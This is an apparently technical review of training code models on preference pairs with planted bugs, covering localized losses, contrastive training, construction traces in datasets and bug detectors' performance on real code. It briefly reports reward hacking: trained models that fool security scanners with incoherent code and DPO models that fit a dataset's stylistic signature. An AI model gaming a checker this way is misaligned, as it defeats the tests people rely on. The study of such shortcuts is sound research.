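If only a few tokens separate the programs, the loss could ignore all the others. Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, tried this on security flaws. GPT-4o wrote insecure Python programs and then fixed versions, 9,987 pairs in all, and a standard comparison tool marked the tokens that differed. Their method, localized preference optimization, uses the margin

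$$
\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|c|}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{changed in } c} \log \pi(c_t) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|r|}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{changed in } r} \log \pi(r_t)
$$

and the loss

$$
L = -\log \text{sigmoid}(\Delta - \gamma) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{unchanged in } c} \log \pi(c_t).
$$

Each token's probability still depends on the prompt and the preceding text. The lengths of the two answers are |c| and |r|, and γ is a target that Δ should exceed. The method builds on SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no frozen copy. The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the rest of the secure program. For `last_index`, the first part of the loss would contain only `-1` and `0`, so training could no longer widen the margin by making the later lines less likely after a `0`.

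Saqib and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the secure programs and explanations of the flaws, then applied one of the preference methods. The table gives their results for StarCoder2. "Insecure" is the share of valid programs in which automatic security scanners found at least one problem, and "solved" is the share of ordinary coding tasks the model got right on the first attempt.

| Training | Insecure | Solved |
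|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then localized loss | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| The same without localization | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| The same without the fine-tuning term in the loss | 8.0% | 27.4% |

DPO on whole programs gave no improvement over fine-tuning alone here, while the localized loss removed nearly two-thirds of the insecure programs that remained after fine-tuning. Without the term for unchanged text, the model became even more "secure" but much worse at programming. Saqib and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and over-complicated code, and warn that a scanner can mistake incoherent code for secure code. The localized loss also made a different model, Mistral-7B, worse at programming, cutting the share of ordinary tasks it solved from 37.1% after fine-tuning to 28.7%.

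Deshmukh and colleagues found a similar dependence on the extra term in their maths experiments. Without a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, a loss on only the changed stretches achieved 73% of their best result, and a loss on the whole answers achieved 78%. When they added SFT on the model's own correct answers, the localized loss gave the best result and the whole-answer loss achieved 92% of it. So the case for localizing the loss is fairly good, but only with something that protects the rest of the text.

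Softer versions give tokens different weights. Fodeh and colleagues add a penalty to the DPO loss wherever the model gives a token of the *chosen* answer too low a probability. This raised the labelling scores of all six models in their medical test by 1.3 to 6.6 points over fine-tuning alone. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead weakens the penalty on tokens of the rejected answer where it would probably interfere with good behaviour. Target-DPO aims the loss at faulty parts of code.

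None of this removes a construction trace by itself. A comparison tool marks every difference between the programs. If the original has a comment that the copy lacks, the comment's tokens count as "changed", and a localized loss concentrates on them along with the bug. Saqib and colleagues' data may have this problem, because they ran security scanners on the secure programs and had GPT-4o revise them, but did neither for the insecure ones. Their trained models sometimes added needless error handling, which could come from the revisions, though the researchers did not test for this.

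### Contrastive training with a harmless rewrite

Contrastive training uses three programs instead of two. An *anchor* is the original program, a *positive* is a rewrite that behaves in the same way, and a *hard negative* is a copy with a planted bug. The model turns each program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training pulls the anchor and the positive together while pushing the negative away. For `last_index`, the positive might be

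```python
def last_index(items, target):
    for k in reversed(range(len(items))):
        if items[k] == target:
            return k
    return -1
```

and the negative would be the copy whose loop stops before position 0. On the page, the buggy copy looks far more like the anchor than the rewrite does. A model that judged programs by their surface would get this example wrong.

The usual loss for this is InfoNCE:

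$$
L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{\text{sim}(a,n)/\tau}},
$$

where a is the anchor, p the positive and n runs over the negatives. The similarity is typically the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and τ is a constant that sharpens the differences. Suppose that τ is 0.1 and an untrained model gives the rewrite a similarity of 0.80 and the buggy copy 0.98. The loss is 1.95. If training moves these to 0.95 and 0.60, the loss falls to 0.03.

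With a single negative, the formula reduces to −log sigmoid((sim(a,p) − sim(a,n))/τ). This is the loss used to train a reward model on a preference pair, with similarities in place of scores.

In *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts*, Ding, Buratti and colleagues (2022) pre-trained a model named DISCO on automatically generated rewrites of programs and, as negatives, copies with injected security bugs. DISCO did better than earlier models at detecting vulnerable code and at recognizing programs that do the same thing, with about 5% as much training data. These results suggest that training on bugged negatives can be useful, but they don't show which features of the negatives the model used.

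The third program can block some shortcuts. If the same tool makes both the rewrite and the buggy copy, and it strips the comments from every program it edits, the absence of comments doesn't help to separate them. But a trace that appears only in the negatives can still serve as a shortcut. If a language model writes the bugs and leaves odd spacing around them, while a fixed script does the rewriting, then pushing oddly spaced programs away from the anchor lowers the loss.

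### Why the loss cannot separate fault from trace

A model with just two features shows the problem exactly. Let the reward be

$$
r = w_{\text{bug}} \cdot (\text{no bug}) + w_{\text{trace}} \cdot (\text{trace}),
$$

and suppose that in every training pair the chosen program is ahead by 1 on the "no bug" feature and by s on the trace feature. The size of s reflects how strongly the trace shows up in the model's representation compared with the bug. The margin on each training pair is w_bug + s·w_trace.

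When s = 2, a reward that uses only the bug, with weights (3, 0), gives a margin of 3, and so does a reward that uses only the trace, with weights (0, 1.5). The loss is 0.05 in both cases, and no amount of data with the same trace would favour either reward.

What the model ends up with therefore depends on the route that training takes. The gradient of the margin is always (1, s), so every step adds s times as much to the trace weight as to the bug weight. Starting from zero,

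$$
w_{\text{trace}} = s \cdot w_{\text{bug}}
$$

holds throughout training, and the margin on the training pairs is w_bug(1 + s²). On a new pair without the trace, the margin is w_bug. On a pair where the trace points the wrong way, such as a buggy program with comments and a correct one without, it is

$$
w_{\text{bug}} - s \cdot w_{\text{trace}} = w_{\text{bug}}(1 - s^2).
$$

At s = 1 the two programs tie, and at s = 2 the buggy program wins. For each case, the next table shows the probability that the model gives to the correct program being better when training stops at a margin of 3.

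| Trace strength s | w_bug | Training pairs | Trace absent | Trace reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 95% | 92% | 86% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 82% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 95% | 65% | 14% |

The training column is the same in every row. Even removing the trace at test time isn't a strong enough check. With s = 2, the model still picks the right program without the trace, though with less confidence, and only the reversed pairs show how much it relies on the trace. A strong trace also slows learning about the bug, because the margin widens and the gradient shrinks before w_bug has grown much.

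Long traces have an extra advantage in DPO because the loss adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens. Suppose the original `last_index` has a comment of ten tokens, each with a probability of 30%, and training raises each to 50%. This adds 5.1 to the difference in log probabilities. The earlier shift at the edited token, from 90% to 95% for `-1` and from 8% to 2% for `0`, added 1.44. Most of the margin can therefore come from learning to write comments. A comment above the loop also breaks the exact cancellation, because the code after it no longer follows the same text in both programs.

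The toy model leaves out a lot. A real model can't read "no bug" directly from the code. To notice that the faulty loop never checks position 0, it has to work out where `range` stops. Training may have to build that ability, whereas the comment is visible from the start, so a real model may learn the shortcut more readily than in the table. But a model that already understands loops before this training may have a strong bug feature, which amounts to a smaller s.

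Traces also vary from pair to pair. If some training pairs have no trace, the bug weight and the trace weight no longer grow in a fixed ratio. The pairs without a trace keep increasing the bug weight after the pairs with a trace have stopped contributing much.

The optimizer Adam, which rescales each weight's steps separately, would make the two weights grow equally instead of in the ratio s. The reversed margin would then be w_bug(1 − s), so the programs would still tie at s = 1 and the buggy one would still win at s = 2. A standard penalty on large weights doesn't help in the plain version, because it shrinks both weights by the same proportion. The toy model is good evidence that the loss permits a shortcut, but it can't show how often real models take one.

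### How much the two answers should differ

Two studies from 2025 give what looks like opposite advice about choosing pairs. Huang and Goyal, who found that DPO on more similar chat answers tended to work better, combined three measurements into a score called DCRM:

$$
\text{DCRM} = \frac{\text{sigmoid}(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.
$$

The numerator of DCRM grows with r_Δ, the gap between the two answers' scores from a separate reward model. The denominator contains the edit distance e_Δ and the difference p_Δ between the answers' log probabilities before training. DCRM is high when the desired difference is large relative to the total difference. Across the models that Huang and Goyal trained, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on a chat benchmark, somewhat stronger than r_Δ, e_Δ, or p_Δ had alone.

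Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend keeping the pairs whose two responses differ most in reward score. They trained a reward model on human preference data, scored all the pairs with it, and then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the widest gaps. A Llama-2 chat model trained with the new reward model won 89.8% of comparisons with the reference answers, compared with 80.1% when the reward model was trained on all the data.

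The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lin and colleagues measure the difference in reward, which is the numerator of DCRM, and don't address how much of the text differs. Huang and Goyal also found that larger reward gaps went with better results (a correlation of 0.43). A pair could satisfy both findings if a small edit had a large effect on quality, as it should in a good single-bug pair. With the same reward gap as a typical chat pair, the `last_index` pair would have a DCRM dozens of times higher because its two programs differ so little.

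But the reward gap may differ between pairs. If a reward model misses the off-by-one error, it will give both programs nearly the same score, and DCRM will rate an excellent pair as worthless. A comment that appears only in the original could raise the pair's DCRM score if the reward model scores comments highly enough to outweigh the extra edit distance. Both studies rely on a reward model to identify useful differences, so neither method can distinguish the bug from the traces of planting it.

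Lin and colleagues favor large gaps mainly because human labels on close pairs are unreliable. When GPT-4 rejudged a sample of their data, it agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. This argument also applies less well to planted bugs, because a failing test can make the label just as reliable for a subtle fault as for an obvious one. Keeping only pairs with large gaps would discard the bugs that the reward model can't yet detect. Lin and colleagues found a similar cost when they kept less than about half of their data. Results got worse, which they attributed to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

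Deshmukh and colleagues tested the effect of edit size more directly. They held correctness fixed and changed only how much of a small model's wrong maths answer a stronger model rewrote. When the rewrites changed an average of 276 tokens, the trained model solved 56% of the problems it had previously failed. With 879 changed tokens it solved 30%, and with 1,061 it solved 25%. The larger rewrites also hurt its performance more on other problems from the same benchmark.

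That supports small differences, but it may not fully apply to planted bugs. Deshmukh and colleagues corrected the model's own mistakes, whereas a builder of single-bug pairs usually breaks someone else's correct program, so the model in training might never have written either version. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that whether the model wrote the programs itself can matter for code. They had the model DeepSeek-Coder write several solutions to each problem and labeled them with unit tests. DPO on pairs of these solutions raised its score on a set of short Python tasks from 74.3% to 76.5%, while DPO on pairs written by a different model lowered it from 74.3% to 73.5%.

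## Traces of construction found in preference data

A model can learn a shortcut only if the training data contains a trace of it. Researchers have found traces in several collections of preference pairs, including one made of planted bugs. Separate evidence is needed to show that a trace is in the data, that a model can learn it, and that a trained model relied on it. There is little evidence that trained models have relied on these traces.

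### Comments in Code-Preference-Pairs

Code-Preference-Pairs is a widely used public collection of pairs with planted bugs, which Vezora created and released in 2024 to train models to find and fix bugs. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared it with four other preference collections in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They report that it contains over 55,000 pairs in several programming languages. In each pair, the accepted program works and includes inline explanations, while the rejected program has small, unmarked planted bugs.

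If that description fits most of the pairs, comments predict the label. Chen and colleagues also mention removing error comments, which, according to *RightDiff*, keeps style from revealing the label.

Removing error comments doesn't achieve that, because the explanations are in the other program. Suppose the pair for `last_index` looked like this before cleaning:

```python
    # walk backwards, so the first match is the last position
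    for i in range(len(xs)-1, -1, -1):   # chosen

    # bug: the loop never checks position 0
    for i in range(len(xs)-1, 0, -1):    # rejected
```

(The labels at the ends of the lines are for the reader.) Before cleaning, each program has one comment, so a model can identify the chosen program from the wording of the comments but not from their number. Cleaning removes only the rejected program's comment, so a model can then get the pair right by counting comments.

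The benchmark in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* avoids this by removing comments from the code by default when it tests correctness, efficiency or security. *RightDiff* may also have used a different version of Code-Preference-Pairs, since it credits the collection to a 2026 paper rather than Vezora.

Some of the pairs seem to have no bug. Djuhera and colleagues scored both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. Among the pairs with small gaps between the scores, they found some whose programs did exactly the same thing and differed only in that the chosen one had more commentary, so a model could learn only from the commentary. They don't say how many such pairs they found.

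By the same scores, the reward model agreed with the label more often on Code-Preference-Pairs than on the other four collections, where it agreed on only 70–80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that missing features and syntax errors make bad code easy to recognize, but comments could explain the agreement just as well. A reward model that scores commented code higher, like the one in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, could agree with many of these labels without detecting any bugs.

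There is good reason to think the comment trace exists, and any language model could detect it. Its strength is unclear because none of these papers reports how often the chosen program has more comments than the rejected one. The data are public, so this would be easy to count.

### Results of training on the pairs

Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with DPO on each of the five collections in turn, using the same training settings. Both models had already had ordinary fine-tuning on the same general data. The table gives some of the scores before and after training on Code-Preference-Pairs.

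| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python tasks) | 57.93 | 70.68 | 72.66 | 84.54 |
| HumanEval+ (the same tasks, more tests) | 43.29 | 50.61 | 55.85 | 65.49 |
| ARC-C (school science questions) | 54.95 | 45.05 | 59.22 | 59.56 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 60.41 | 53.38 | 60.85 | 61.22 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 76.40 | 69.93 | 73.17 | 70.48 |
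| Average of all 14 benchmarks | 50.09 | 50.16 | 56.55 | 58.11 |

No other collection gave either model a higher score on the two coding benchmarks. But Llama lost almost ten points on ARC-C and about seven on HellaSwag, so its overall average barely changed. Qwen's ARC-C score hardly changed. Djuhera and colleagues also trained six other models on the pairs, and the overall average rose for four and fell for two.

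HumanEval runs the programs and ignores comments, so the gains show that the training helped the models write working code. But some or all of the gains may have come from the comments rather than the bugs, because a model that writes out what a line should do may then write a better line. Training on the same pairs without comments would have separated the two effects, but Djuhera and colleagues did not do this.

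Much of the gain doesn't require planted bugs. TuluDPO, a general collection of preference pairs, raised Llama's HumanEval score to 67.24 and Qwen's to 80.49. Code-Preference-Pairs beat it by only three or four points, though with about a fifth as many pairs.

The stricter tests in HumanEval+ offer a rough check on whether the models got better at avoiding subtle bugs. Before DPO, Llama's solutions failed the stricter tests on about 25% of the HumanEval tasks it had solved. After training on planted bugs, the share was 28%. For Qwen it stayed at about 23%. If the pairs had mainly taught the models to avoid subtle bugs, these shares should have fallen. The newly solved tasks may be harder than the old ones, which would raise the shares, but the check gives no sign of a special skill with subtle bugs.

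Llama's declines in performance are just as hard to interpret. Code-Preference-Pairs contains only code, and training on such narrow data could make a model worse at science questions even if the pairs had no traces of planting. The near-identical programs could also have caused likelihood displacement, where DPO lowers the probability of good answers along with bad ones. Neither explanation accounts for Qwen's much smaller declines.

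Djuhera and colleagues later built UltraMix from selected pairs in all five collections. After training on it, Llama scored 69.05 on HumanEval, close to its best result, and 58.70 on ARC-C. This fits the idea that narrow data caused the losses, although UltraMix also changed which code pairs the model saw.

The filtering for UltraMix probably didn't remove the comment trace. Djuhera and colleagues kept only pairs in which their reward model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. For the first version of the mixture, they also required the chosen answers from Code-Preference-Pairs to be in roughly the top fifth by score. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with comments, these filters would have increased the share of pairs that contain the trace.

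### A stray marker in rejected answers

The clearest published trace is in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, which covers chat, safety, maths and code. Chen and colleagues found it while preparing data to train their judge. In every pair from one source, only the rejected answer contained a marker that chat software uses to open a new turn in a conversation. That source supplies about 30% of the collection, mostly maths and code.

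The trace in these answers still comes from how someone made the rejected ones, even though none has a planted bug. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the chosen answers from this source typically had a single turn, while the rejected ones had several. The model writing the rejected answers probably continued past the end of its answer into an imaginary next turn.

A judge that used only the marker would get the affected 30% of pairs right. If it guessed on the other 70%, it would get half of those right, for a score of 65% on the whole collection.

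Chen and colleagues dropped the whole source, which left about 54,000 Skywork pairs. Deleting only the marker would have left the difference in the number of turns, much as deleting error comments leaves the explanations. The pairs they took from Code-Preference-Pairs may still have brought in the comment trace.

The trace exists, and a language model can easily detect a single unusual token. But Chen and colleagues removed the affected pairs before training and report no comparison with a judge trained on them, so their work doesn't show that any model relied on the marker. *RightDiff* trained on the Skywork collection in 2026, and its description of the data doesn't mention excluding this source.

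The harm would depend on what the model is trained to do. A model trained with DPO to write answers might just learn not to produce the marker, which is desirable. A model trained as a judge would learn a rule that is useless on answers without stray markers, and it could choose the right answer in this source's maths and code pairs without checking any maths or code.

### The signature of a fixed pair of models

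One way to make preference pairs is to have a large model write every chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. The builder assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so nobody has to compare the two. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this method leaves traces of the two models throughout the data.

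Take any yes-or-no feature of an answer, such as whether it uses bold text. Let p_c be the share of chosen answers with the feature and p_r the share of rejected answers with it. A simple rule always picks the answer with the feature (or always the one without it, if that works better) and guesses when the two answers are alike. Its accuracy is

$$
\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.
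$$

Suppose a preference dataset always labels a large model's answer as better than a small model's. If the large model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, a rule that picks the answer with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, gets 75% of the pairs right without using the content. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in how often they use bold text stays the same.

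An average over the whole collection can also hide the signature. Suppose the large model uses headings in 90% of its maths answers and 10% of its code answers, while the small model uses them in 40% and 60%. The gap is 50 points within each subject, but with equal amounts of maths and code, both models use headings half the time overall, so the feature seems useless. A language model can tell maths from code, so it could still use headings to get 75% of the pairs right.

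Curci and colleagues derive the formula for two answers written independently, which doesn't describe a program and its edited copy. The formula holds for single-bug pairs anyway. Write f = 1 for a program with the feature and f = 0 for one without it. A rule that picks the program with the feature is right if only the chosen program has it, wrong if only the rejected one has it, and right half the time otherwise. Its expected score on a pair is therefore

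$$
\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(\text{chosen}) - f(\text{rejected})\big),
$$

and averaging over all pairs gives the formula, whether or not the two programs are related. If every original has comments and the model that plants the bugs drops them from 40% of the copies, a rule based on comments gets 70% of the pairs right.

Single-bug pairs often have this kind of fixed authorship, because one model plants the bugs in programs that someone else wrote. Bugged-Instruct, Paul and colleagues' collection of planted bugs, is an example. A careful copy keeps most features of the original, so the two programs should usually differ less than two separately written answers would.

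#### How the signature affected training

Curci and colleagues started from a collection of prompts for which many models had written answers and a language model had judged which were better. They made a second version in which Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, and trained six models with DPO on each version. All six raised their average score on a set of benchmarks, two of which tested code, when trained on the original answers. When trained on the new answers, three got worse and the other three stayed level or improved much less.

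Other pairs of models also gave poor results. The prompts were originally chosen for OLMo2-1B, a small model. The original collection raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, whereas data from single pairs of models lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

But the trained models fitted the single-pair data better. Their reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model's implied reward is higher for the chosen answer, was about 27% higher on data from single pairs of models than on the original collection. Curci and colleagues interpret this better fit, which came without better benchmark scores, as reward hacking on the signature.

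That interpretation is reasonable, but other things could contribute to the gap. The judge that ranked the original answers must have made some errors, and inconsistent labels are hard for even a good model to fit. The answers also changed, so the real difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers may have changed too.

Length is the most obvious part of the signature. The answers from Qwen3-4B were longer than those from Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. In the original collection, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs. But length can't fully explain the poor results, because pairs made with OLMo2 models also gave poor results even though the chosen answer was longer in slightly less than half of them.

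Curci and colleagues therefore tested formatting separately. They gave a simple classifier 11 features, such as bold text and hash marks, but not length, and used it to tell chosen from rejected answers to school maths problems. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50%. The classifier reached 83% for a pair of OLMo2 models and 100% for another pair. They picked the second pair to show how extreme the effect can be, so 100% isn't typical.

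These results show that the signature exists and that a very simple model can use it, but the evidence that DPO models used it is indirect. The direct test would be to remove the formatting differences and retrain, but Curci and colleagues considered this impractical because the relevant features vary by subject and nobody can list them all in advance.

Instead, they spread the writing over nine models. They ranked the models in three tiers by benchmark scores, and for each prompt they took the chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one. If the signature was causing the trouble, this should reduce the trouble, because the same model could now write chosen answers for some prompts and rejected answers for others. The table shows the average change in benchmark scores, in points, after training on each kind of data.

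| Trained model | Single pairs of models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models did better with more writers, but the gains were small and well below those from the judged collection. More writers also bring more varied content, which could help even if the signature had no effect. The experiments used general prompts, only some of which involved code, and none of the rejected answers had planted bugs.

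### Familiar originals and new copies

If the working programs come from public sources, a language model may have seen some of them in pretraining. The copy with the planted bug is usually new, so the model could prefer the original because it is familiar. Cleaning the programs wouldn't remove this trace, because it comes from the model's pretraining and not from the text of either program.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used natural bugs to study the effect of familiarity. They took 16,899 single-statement bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects, and searched for both the buggy and the fixed code in the Stack v2, a 68-terabyte collection of public code. All the models they tested had trained on code from this collection. Their search tool stores a compact fingerprint of the code, so a few of its matches may be false.

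For 67% of the bugs, the tool found neither version. It found both versions for 13%, only the fix for 14% and only the bug for 7%. The pairs where it found only the fix are most like single-bug pairs, in which the original may be in the training text but the buggy copy probably isn't.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the tokens of the buggy statement and the fixed one, given the same preceding code. The result depends heavily on how the token probabilities are combined into one score. The table shows how often StarCoder2-7B, an open model for code, preferred the fix.

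| Score | Only fix found | Only bug found | Both found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 68% | 78% | 73% | 76% |
| Highest token probability | 58% | 70% | 65% | 63% |
| Geometric mean | 62% | 44% | 51% | 57% |
| Arithmetic mean | 60% | 38% | 49% | 54% |
| Gini coefficient (how unequal the probabilities are) | 60% | 40% | 48% | 54% |

The geometric mean, which reflects how probable a statement is per token, seems to depend on familiarity. By this measure, StarCoder2-7B scored the fix higher than the bug in 62% of pairs when the Stack v2 contained only the fix, and in 44% when it contained only the bug. For planted bugs, the more useful comparison is with pairs in which the tool found neither version, where the model scored the fix higher in 57%. Compared with that rate, the result was 5 points higher when the model had probably trained on only the fix and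 13 points lower when it had probably trained on only the bug. For another model, SmolLM3, the rate was 2 points lower when only the fix was in the collection.

Even if familiarity is the cause, its effect is small in the direction that matters for single-bug pairs. The groups also differ in other ways, so familiarity may not be the cause. Bugs found without their fix had survived an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project) before someone fixed them, compared with 6,373 for bugs in pairs where only the fix was found. Bugs that survive longer may look more natural, and a model might prefer them for that reason.

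Scores based on the lowest token probability, by contrast, favoured the fix in every group. They did so most strongly when the collection contained only the bug, which is the opposite of what familiarity would produce. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these scores partly reflect correctness. A bug often makes one token surprising, and the lowest probability picks out that token, while an average dilutes it with the others.

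At least one of the published figures for Mellum-4B, the third model in the main comparison, must be wrong. When only the fix was in the collection, it scored better on perplexity in 53% of pairs and on the geometric mean in 64%. Perplexity, another of the scores in the study, is one divided by the geometric mean, so the same statement should always score better on both.

The effect of exposure also depended on the kind of bug. Changed numbers, like the −1 that becomes 0 in `last_index`, were among the most sensitive, and all three models in the main comparison switched preference on them. By the geometric mean, Mellum-4B preferred the fix in 87 of 118 pairs when only the fix was in the collection, but in 56 of 158 when only the bug was. With changed operators, the models preferred the fix whichever version they had probably seen. With unary operators, such as a minus sign or a "not" in front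 of a value, they tended to prefer the bug even when only the fix was in the collection.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also had the models write the missing statement five times for each bug. The models reproduced the exact buggy statement far more often than the exact fix, whichever version was in the collection. They reproduced the bug most often when the collection contained only the bug. When it contained only the fix, StarCoder2 wrote the fix somewhat more often, while SmolLM3 improved little or not at all.

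None of these models had gone through preference training on the pairs, so the study doesn't show that a trained judge or code-writing model relies on familiarity. It also doesn't measure how many originals in a collection such as Code-Preference-Pairs were in a model's earlier training text. The risk is probably greater for reward models than for DPO. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy that has seen the same earlier text, so a familiar original starts with no advantage. A reward model makes no such correction, and if its internal states reflect familiarity, training on single-bug pairs could teach it to score familiar code higher.

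## Detectors and repair models trained on planted bugs and tried on real code

Researchers planted bugs to train bug detectors years before anyone used planted bugs for preference training, and they have often tested the detectors on natural bugs. A detector usually reads one program at a time and labels it buggy or clean. Its training data are often single-bug pairs split into separate examples, with the original labelled clean and the altered copy labelled buggy.

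Doubts about what such detectors learn go back to at least 2019, when *Neural Bug Finding* concluded that they work because they pick up common textual patterns that accompany bugs. It also warned that a naive test can give very misleading results. *DeepMutants* (2021) found that detectors did best on the kind of mutants they had trained on. Training on stronger mutants, which fit the surrounding code better, improved performance on real bugs by 5.82%.

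### Good test scores and useless warnings

The fullest study of the gap is from He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*. They worked with three types of bug in Python, which look like this in `last_index`:

| Bug type | Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse (a wrong variable from the same scope) | `if xs[i] == t:` | `if xs[i] == i:` |
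| Wrong binary operator | `if xs[i] == t:` | `if xs[i] is t:` |
| Swapped arguments | `last_index(xs, t)` | `last_index(t, xs)` |

Earlier detectors for such bugs had scored over 90% accuracy on planted bugs. But when researchers ran them on real software projects, fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct, and for one detector only 2% were. A detector's *precision* is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of all the bugs that it finds.

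It's tempting to conclude that the detectors had learned something about planting and nothing about bugs. But low precision alone doesn't show this, because bugs are rare in real code. Let b be the share of functions with a bug, r the recall, and f the share of clean functions that the detector wrongly flags. Then

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.
$$

A detector's precision depends on how common bugs are, even if its ability to tell buggy functions from clean ones stays the same. A detector that catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of clean functions has 90% accuracy and 90% precision if half the functions are buggy. If one function in a thousand is buggy, then among 100,000 functions the same detector finds 90 of the 100 bugs and raises 9,990 false alarms, so its precision is 0.9%.

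### Separating rarity from the kind of bug

He and colleagues separated the two effects with three test sets for variable misuse. The first had 336 clean functions and a copy of each with one planted bug. The second kept the clean functions but replaced the planted bugs with 336 real ones from the histories of public projects. The third added tens of thousands of clean functions to the second, for a total of 61,539.

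The detector, a language model for code called CuBERT trained on planted bugs, was close to perfect on the first set. On real bugs, its precision fell by 7 points and its recall by 56. With the extra clean functions added, precision was only 3%.

In another of their experiments, a detector trained only on planted bugs had 35.4% recall and 3.4% precision on the third set. It found 119 of the 336 bugs and wrongly flagged about 3,350 clean functions, or 5.4% of them. By a rough calculation, the same detector would raise about 18 false alarms on the second set's 336 clean functions and have 87% precision there, so the rarity of bugs in the third set is enough by itself to lower precision from 87% to 3%.

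Precision fell slightly between the first two sets because the detector found fewer bugs, so false alarms made up a larger share of its warnings. The number of false alarms didn't increase, since both sets have the same clean functions.

Almost the whole effect of switching from planted to real bugs was therefore that the detector missed more of them. Its measured ability to find bugs fell by more than half. Missing comments or odd spacing can't explain the drop, because planting changed only one variable name. The likelier reason is that a variable chosen at random often looks out of place, while programmers confuse variables that look alike. For example, He and colleagues' later detector found a real bug in which a function checked `x_px` twice instead of checking `x_px` and then `y_px`.

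Experiments with BugLab, which trains its bug planter alongside the detector, fit this account. He and colleagues trained one type of model on randomly planted bugs and, separately, on BugLab's bugs. For variable misuse, BugLab's bugs raised recall on real code from 36% to 51%, but precision stayed near 1%. The two training procedures also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

Precision is probably even lower on real code than on the third test set, which has one bug for every 183 clean functions. He and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in 2,000 functions in real code has a bug. At that rate, the detector in the calculation would have a precision of about 0.3%.

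### A second round of training on real bugs

As a remedy, He and colleagues train the model in two phases. For variable misuse, the first phase used 147,409 clean functions and an equal number of copies with planted bugs. The second used 118,888 clean functions and only 626 real bugs. The model learns what to look for in the first phase, then learns what real bugs look like and how rare they are in the second.

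The first phase included a contrastive loss term that pushed apart the model's embeddings of each original program and its buggy copy. Leaving it out lowered final precision by four or five points for variable misuse and wrong operators, with little change in recall. So directly comparing near-identical programs helped a little, at least when training on real bugs followed.

The table gives precision and recall, in percent, on real bugs at their realistic rarity.

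| Training | Variable misuse | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, half the data | 3.4 / 35.4 | 9.7 / 49.1 | 1.3 / 39.8 |
| Real bugs, rare | 0 / 0 | 47.7 / 25.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Both sets mixed together | 5.7 / 24.1 | 13.0 / 41.6 | 2.0 / 32.9 |
| Planted bugs, then rare planted bugs | 35.6 / 6.3 | 26.9 / 5.9 | 44.2 / 7.7 |
| Planted bugs, then rare real bugs | 64.8 / 13.7 | 52.3 / 44.0 | 73.7 / 5.7 |

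The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the kind of bug used in the second phase. Making planted bugs rare already raises precision a lot, mostly because the model then rarely flags anything. When real bugs replace the planted ones in that phase, the detector for variable misuse finds 46 bugs instead of 21 and raises 25 false alarms instead of 38. The detector for wrong operators finds 216 bugs instead of 29, but its false alarms also rise, from 79 to 197.

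Swapped arguments are an exception. For this bug type, adding real bugs to the training cut false alarms from 24 to 5, but it also reduced the number of bugs found from 19 to 14. Across all possible warning thresholds, the two-phase detector had no clear advantage over one trained only on planted bugs.

For variable misuse, the final detector misses 86% of the real bugs, more than the detector trained only on planted ones. It is still much more usable, because a programmer can read its 71 warnings but not the other detector's 3,469.

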